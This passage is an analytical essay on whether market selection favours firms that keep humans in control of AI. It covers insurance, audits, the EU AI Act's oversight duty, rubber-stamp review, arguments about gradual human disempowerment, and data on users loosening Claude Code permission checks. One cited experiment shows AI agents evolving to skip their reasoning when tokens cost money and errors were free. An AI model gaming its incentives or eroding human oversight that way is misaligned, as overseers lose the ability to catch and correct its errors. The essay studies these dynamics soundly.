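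Insurers have been able to use these clauses since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). More insurers have been seeking regulators' permission to do so, but Jergler's sources did not expect to know how widely insurers would use the clauses until policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, where claims may be disputed if a policy doesn't mention AI. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

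Shared models give insurers one good reason for caution. If all the firms an insurer covers use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has to pay all their claims in the same year.

Other insurers see a business opportunity. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will offer a policy for American firms whose AI agents handle payments, customer service and core operations. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy covers agents that exceed their authorized scope, act without required approval or fail to operate within established controls. It can also cover decisions made without human involvement. But no one can tell whether an agent has exceeded its scope or controls unless someone has set them first.

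### Auditors

Auditors and investors still look for a named person to hold accountable. American law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Audit firms must also disclose which partner led each audit. AI can do much of the bookkeeping and checking, but it can't certify the reports or serve as the named partner.

Someone can sign off on work without understanding the tools used to produce it. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reviewed how the six largest audit firms used AI and other automated tools. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

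Audits of the AI itself are less developed. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided the law didn't apply to theirs. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so the law gave applicants little basis for judging those employers.

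### The duty to keep people in charge

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring human control. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice if they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The employer or lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision.

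The duty does not yet apply, because the EU postponed it in the summer of 2026, when it was due to take effect that August. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the act's third annex, which include hiring and judging individuals' creditworthiness. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty itself is unchanged, and rules on telling people they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real because they mainly postpone deadlines.

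### Real and ceremonial control

A firm can formally satisfy an oversight rule by giving someone a screen and an approve button. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. To keep these structures from interfering with the work, organizations separate them from daily activity and avoid close inspection.

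Human control is real if a person can change what the system does and does so when it is wrong, but only ceremonial if the person would approve whatever it proposed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the description of its process, but a doctor could not read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

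Ceremonial control can satisfy Hannan and Freeman's definition of accountability. The insurer has a rule that a doctor must sign, and a signature for every case, so its account is consistent. That account holds up only until someone checks how much the doctor actually decided. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court examined Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for alleged fraud and found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

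The person overseeing an automated system may also take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses to absorb a crash. They protect the technology and its makers by taking responsibility for a system they barely control. In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators blamed both the driver's inattention and Uber's weak safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

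Punishment does little to improve control if nobody can detect the violation. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulates agents that can gain by filing false reports, and varies how often an auditor inspects a report, whether an inspection can reveal a falsehood, and how severe the penalty is. In a simplified version, let a be the chance of an inspection, k the chance that it reveals the falsehood, s the penalty and g the gain from lying. The threat deters a self-interested agent only if

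a × k × s > g

No penalty is large enough if k is zero, as it is for a bank that inspects every loan decision but can't tell good reasons from invented ones.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Even a conscientious reviewer may accept a machine's mistake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

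Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners at an American child welfare agency where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They could read the allegations and the family's records, and they had the authority to disagree.

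Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen results where the AI outperformed people. Human review may therefore add less as AI improves, at least on tasks where people have no information that the system lacks.

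Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies call for. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A firm could test its own oversight by planting errors among the cases its staff review. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of such errors, the firm would need to see the reviewer catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

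### Doing without a person in the loop

If reviewers miss so many errors, a firm might offer its audiences other assurances. It could have outside certifiers check its controls, keep protected logs of what happened, and carry insurance to compensate anyone it harms. A customer who gets correct work, and prompt compensation for any harm, may not care whether a person approved each step.

Certificates can be ceremonial too. For example, a firm can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI, but the certificate does not cover individual decisions. A check that covers only the form of the evidence can miss errors. In one of Han's experiments, a group of AI agents received a report that was in the correct format but contradicted the evidence. The group's final answers were right 50 percentage points more often when a check compared reports with the evidence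 than when it covered only their format.

Some audiences have already accepted operations in which nobody approves each action:

| Audience | What it accepts | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| American securities regulator | Automated trading | Automatic limits on orders, and a yearly certification of the controls by the broker's chief executive |
| California's transport regulators | Taxis without drivers | Permits, insurance and a communication link to the company's staff |
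| American medical regulator | Some narrow diagnostic tests, such as one for diabetic eye disease | Clinical evidence that the test is accurate |
| Some insurers | AI agents that act for a business | Premiums, and limits on what the policy covers |

The eye test won approval in 2018 as the first AI system that could give a screening result without a doctor interpreting it. Its maker accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. California had to adapt its traffic law for driverless taxis because police had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of violation instead.

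In each of these cases, a company still answers for the system and its staff can suspend it, so the firm can keep accountable human control without a person approving each trade, trip or diagnosis. These audiences have not accepted an operation that nobody can stop or that nobody answers for. Their acceptance also depends on being able to check the results. Trading losses and crashes are easy to see, but an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may never find out about the mistake.

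## Does selection favor firms that keep humans in control?

If audiences keep demanding that companies answer for their AI systems and be able to stop them, firms with accountable human control should outlast firms without it. Structural inertia theory gives this conclusion some support. But Hannan and Freeman wrote about organizations in which people made the decisions, so anyone who applies their theory to human control has to add premises.

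### The argument for human control

1. Selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. (Hannan and Freeman)
2. Accountable human control makes a firm more reliable and better able to account for its actions. (Added)
3. Removing that control changes the firm's form of authority, which is a core feature. (Hannan and Freeman ranked authority as core; the application to AI is added)
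4. Attempts to change core features raise the mortality hazard. (Hannan and Freeman)

If all four premises are true, a firm that keeps humans in control is better at what selection rewards and also avoids a dangerous change.

These benefits don't depend on each other. Premises 1 and 2 compare firms that have human control with firms that lack it, whatever their history, while premises 3 and 4 apply only to firms that give up human control.

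Premise 2 is the weakest. Reviewers catch some errors, especially when they have information the system lacks, but they also accept many of the system's mistakes. The premise's claim about accountability is stronger than its claim about reliability, because courts and auditors still want a person or company to answer for what happened. Premise 3 is false for a firm whose staff only applied fixed rules that someone else still controls. Decent evidence supports Premise 4 for some deep changes, but not as a general law.

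### The argument against it

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical future in which competition pushes firms to give up control to AI systems. At first, people check the systems' work carefully. After months or years without a correction, firms drop the checks to save money. They then give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire, and firms that resist these changes lose to their competitors.

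Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI systems and concludes that selection will favor systems that spread at people's expense. The claim about firms is one step in this argument, and it could be true even if AI systems never become selfish.

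Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar view of firms by another route. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people could lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In the economy, they expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They give four reasons:

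- AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and resources.
- A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training.
- Employers have to follow wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI.
- Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

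The third reason has weakened since 2025 as more AI rules have taken effect, although the EU has postponed its human oversight requirement.

The two sides disagree mainly about what puts a firm at a disadvantage. Hannan and Freeman thought customers and investors punish firms for erratic performance and poor explanations. Hendrycks thinks competition hurts firms that are slow or have high costs, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Each view probably fits some markets. A hospital choosing a blood laboratory has good reason to care about rare errors, while a shop buying advertising copy may care mostly about the price. Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with data on which firms survived.

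### Two replies

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer Hendrycks by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals. People decide which systems to copy, so they can select for obedience, as breeders do with dogs. Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines became much safer while they competed for passengers, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

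Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition doesn't have to erode safety if customers want safety, regulators enforce it and the law makes firms pay for harm. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power because it can cause harm in many more ways. The airline example applies best to AI work whose failures are as easy to see as a crash.

They also point out that companies borrow ideas from one another, which makes technological change less like biological evolution. If firms could easily copy AI-run operations from their rivals, human control could disappear from an industry through adaptation rather than selection, without any firm failing. The harder it is for firms to change their form of authority, the more the outcome depends on which firms start up and which fail.

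Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence and give little attention to people who interpret what is happening, organize and resist. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. That is a good reason to doubt that selection will work the same way everywhere, since a firm that could thrive without human control in one country might be illegal in another.

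The evidence that resistance will succeed is weaker. Jedlička discusses the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but concedes that such revolts often had only a brief effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to shape the laws meant to protect human influence. If they are right, the rules that now favor human control could weaken as firms without it succeed.

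### Whether errors cost anything

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the debate with Boudry about AI and natural selection in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues thought such arguments were too abstract, so they ran an experiment, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Each population had 20 AI agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

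In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The new agent's instructions were an altered copy of those used by one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, a third set of populations had no payments and lost two random agents each round. The table shows the average share of correct answers over ten runs.

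| Condition | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| No payments | 38% | 67% |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. In the first round, the average agent lost roughly 215 units under fines (100 − 0.63 × 500) and 209 under token charges (100 − 309). The markets had opposite results because agents need tokens to work through a problem. Where tokens cost money and errors didn't, the agents that skipped the work survived, and one set of surviving instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory".

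Human review could disappear from firms in the same way, even if nobody wants worse decisions, as long as firms pay for review but not for errors. The experiment also resembles the world of Hannan and Freeman's 1977 paper, since no agent changed its own instructions and all the change came from failures and new foundings.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues has clear limits as evidence about firms. They tested only one model and one kind of task. Accuracy also rose without selection, though the increase was not statistically significant, so part of the rise to 94% may come from the way the model rewrites instructions. Neither market charged for both errors and tokens, although most real firms pay something for both.

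Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model firms that do face both costs. Each firm decides how much to spend on checking its AI agents' work, and the decision depends heavily on how much of the harm from unchecked errors it has to pay for. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that a decision is harmful, r the share of harmful decisions that a reviewer catches, D the damage from each one, ℓ the share of the damage that the firm pays for, and c the cost of a review. Review saves the firm money if

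p × r × ℓ × D > c

The firm may pay for damage through court judgments, insurance premiums or lost customers. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an AI's loan decisions does $5,000 of damage, a human reviewer catches half of these harmful decisions, and each review costs $2. If the firm pays for all the damage, a review saves it $2.50 on average. If it pays for less than 80%, review costs more than it saves. If the AI improves until only one decision in 2,000 is harmful, a review saves at most $1.25, so a firm that looks only at its costs will stop reviewing decisions even if it pays for all the damage.

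A small firm has less reason to pay for review because it can't lose more than it owns. A firm with $1 million in assets and no insurance would pay for at most 2% of the damage if its system caused $50 million of it. Courts alone may therefore do little to make small start-ups keep people in control, but an insurer or a large customer could require it in advance.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that the current arrangement of people checking AI systems' work is unstable, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result, and because firms that automate junior jobs train fewer of the experts they will later need as reviewers. These are predictions from a model rather than findings about real firms, but they suggest that c will rise relative to the cost of the work.

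*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses another model to explain why competing firms might automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but most of the money those workers stop spending would have gone to other firms. The problem is worst in industries with many small firms, where each one bears little of the lost demand it causes. The model can't show which firms survive, because it assumes they are all alike. It is also about jobs rather than control, and a firm could dismiss most of its staff and still leave a few people with the power to stop its systems.

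*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people and AI systems as two interacting populations. Behavior that benefits people slows the immediate spread of AI systems but strengthens the people who support those systems. In the model, selection stops favoring such behavior once AI systems can restore themselves well enough without human help. Selection among firms could work similarly. Firms would keep people in control as long as those people supplied something AI couldn't, such as a medical license, and would have less reason to afterward.

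### Firms that never have to convert

The argument for human control has a large gap. Premise 4 is that changing a core feature is dangerous, but a start-up that has run on AI since its founding has nothing to change. Inertia then preserves its lack of human control, just as it preserves the credit committee at an old bank.

Premises 1 and 2 may still be true of such a start-up, so it may fail sooner than a firm with human control. But a high failure rate doesn't keep a kind of firm rare if founders keep starting new ones. When a population has settled into a steady state,

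number of firms = foundings per year × average life in years

The table applies this to an invented industry.

| | Human-controlled | AI-run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundings per year | 10 | 50 |
| Average life | 20 years | 6 years |
| Number of firms | 200 | 300 |
| Failures per year for every 100 firms | 5 | about 17 |

The AI-run firms fail more than three times as often, yet they make up 60% of the industry. If they start from zero and their failure rate is constant, their number after t years is

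300 × (1 − exp(−t/6))

so they overtake the 200 human-controlled firms after about six and a half years.

Selection favors human control in this industry if "favors" means that human-controlled firms survive longer, which is the sense Hannan and Freeman's theorem addresses. But AI-run firms are more common, and that is what matters to a customer choosing a supplier or a government worried about who controls the economy. The theorem by Hannan and colleagues that median inertia rises over time doesn't settle the question, because it covers only populations that no new firms join.

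The AI-run firms would be in the minority if they lasted less than four years on average, or if people founded fewer than 33 of them a year. Founders and investors might well lose interest after watching most of these firms close. Having more firms also doesn't necessarily mean having more customers. If each human-controlled firm served three times as many customers as an AI-run one, the 200 human-controlled firms would still have two-thirds of the market.

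Conversions to AI control would have the opposite effect. If 2% of human-controlled firms converted each year and then lasted as long as the other AI-run firms, the industry would settle at about 143 human-controlled firms and 317 AI-run ones.

The law could also affect how many AI-run firms people start. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, which would still have a human owner. It considers the objection that successful corporations of this kind would accumulate resources and speed up the loss of human influence. It replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment are political. Such a corporation might give courts a clear defendant with its own assets, but it might also make AI-run firms easier to start. And a human owner who collects the profits doesn't necessarily understand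 or control what the firm does.

### Four kinds of firm

Inertia theory makes different predictions for established firms that keep humans in control, established firms that give up human control, new firms run by AI, and firms that keep humans in control in name only.

| Firm | Prediction | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Established, keeps control | Low failure hazard | Equally reliable AI-run rivals become much cheaper, or conditions change too fast for the firm's procedures |
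| Established, gives up control | Hazard rises during the change and may stay high for years | The old structure becomes more dangerous than the change |
| New and AI-run | High hazard at first, but no danger from conversion | Customers come to trust it more than older firms, or a new legal duty forces it to add human control |
| Control in name only | As safe as real control, and cheaper, while nobody tests it | Courts, insurers or customers start testing it |

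An established firm that keeps humans in control is strongest where mistakes are expensive and customers can trace them to the firm. It is weakest where customers care mainly about price and AI makes few serious errors. Humans can stay in control without approving each action, as they do at brokers that use automated trading, so faster rivals are less of a threat than they may seem.

When an established firm gives up human control, the result depends most on the state of its old business. In the earlier example of a reset clock, a good new structure took 57 years to make up for the danger of the change when the old structure was still sound, but only about six when the old structure no longer suited the environment. A firm with a healthy business can wait for more reliable AI, unless newcomers take its customers in the meantime.

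Such a firm may also find the change hard to undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the mental skills people need to oversee it. A lender that wanted its managers to decide on loans again might find that few of them still could. It would then have to make another core change with less experienced people.

To test whether AI-run firms need human control, researchers would have to compare them with human-controlled firms of the same age and size. A high failure rate among new AI-run firms wouldn't be enough evidence, because most of them will also be small. The theory predicts a difference only if the AI-run firms are less reliable or less able to account for their actions. If their systems made fewer serious errors than people and their owners accepted liability, premise 1 would imply that selection favors the AI-run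 firms.

Firms that keep humans in control in name only are the hardest case for the argument, because a human signature on every decision can satisfy Hannan and Freeman's definition of accountability. Suppose real review costs $300,000 a year more than signing without review, and a firm loses $2 million if someone exposes the practice. Signing without review is then cheaper on average if the yearly chance of exposure is below 15%.

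When audiences demand human control but can't recognize it, selection favors the appearance of control. Firms that pay for real control have higher costs and get no credit. Some firms may end up with only the appearance of control without meaning to deceive anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

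### Removing control one step at a time

A firm can also give up human control so gradually that it never seems to make a core change, as in the earlier example of a lender that kept raising the limit on loans its software could approve. Small steps can escape a regulator too. Suppose people approve all of a lender's decisions, and every three months the lender exempts another 5% of them from approval. After five years, people approve none of the decisions. A regulator that examines only changes affecting more than 10% of decisions at once would not examine any of these steps.

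Inertia does little to prevent such peripheral steps, and nothing in the theory suggests that any of them is dangerous. Premise 4 may therefore not apply to this lender, even though the lender ends up with the same form of authority as one that changed overnight.

Something like this has happened among programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, reports that users reject only 3% of these requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude Code run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which uses an automatic classifier, the default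 on several of its plans.

The programmers may still have been in control. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they paid attention when a decision mattered. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the tool more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the tool more freedom.

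Moving from approval to monitoring can be a sensible use of people's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the level of oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. But the programmers' experience is a poor guide to how safely a lender could make the same move, because a programmer can often see a mistake and undo it, while a lender may not find out that it wrongly refused a customer.

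Firms usually remove a check because reviewers have found no errors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate were 0.3%, reviewers would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 1,000 decisions. At that rate, a firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year would make about 300 errors. Reviewers may also find no errors because they have stopped looking closely. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that using AI weakens people's ability to oversee it, reviewers will find fewer errors as their skills fade, and the firm may take this as a reason to remove more checks.

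The danger for a firm that gives up human control comes later, when a court or a large customer asks who can stop the system and nobody at the firm knows how. The firm then has to hire people, give them authority and rebuild its procedures while it is already in trouble. By that point inertia makes human control harder to restore, because the firm's routines, contracts and remaining staff have adjusted to doing without it.

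A firm could prepare for this by setting a limit on the total share of decisions that nobody can stop, and by practicing, as armies do in peacetime. A lender, for example, could shut down its system for one day every three months and have its staff decide on loans. This would be expensive, and a rival that never practiced would look just as safe until its system failed.
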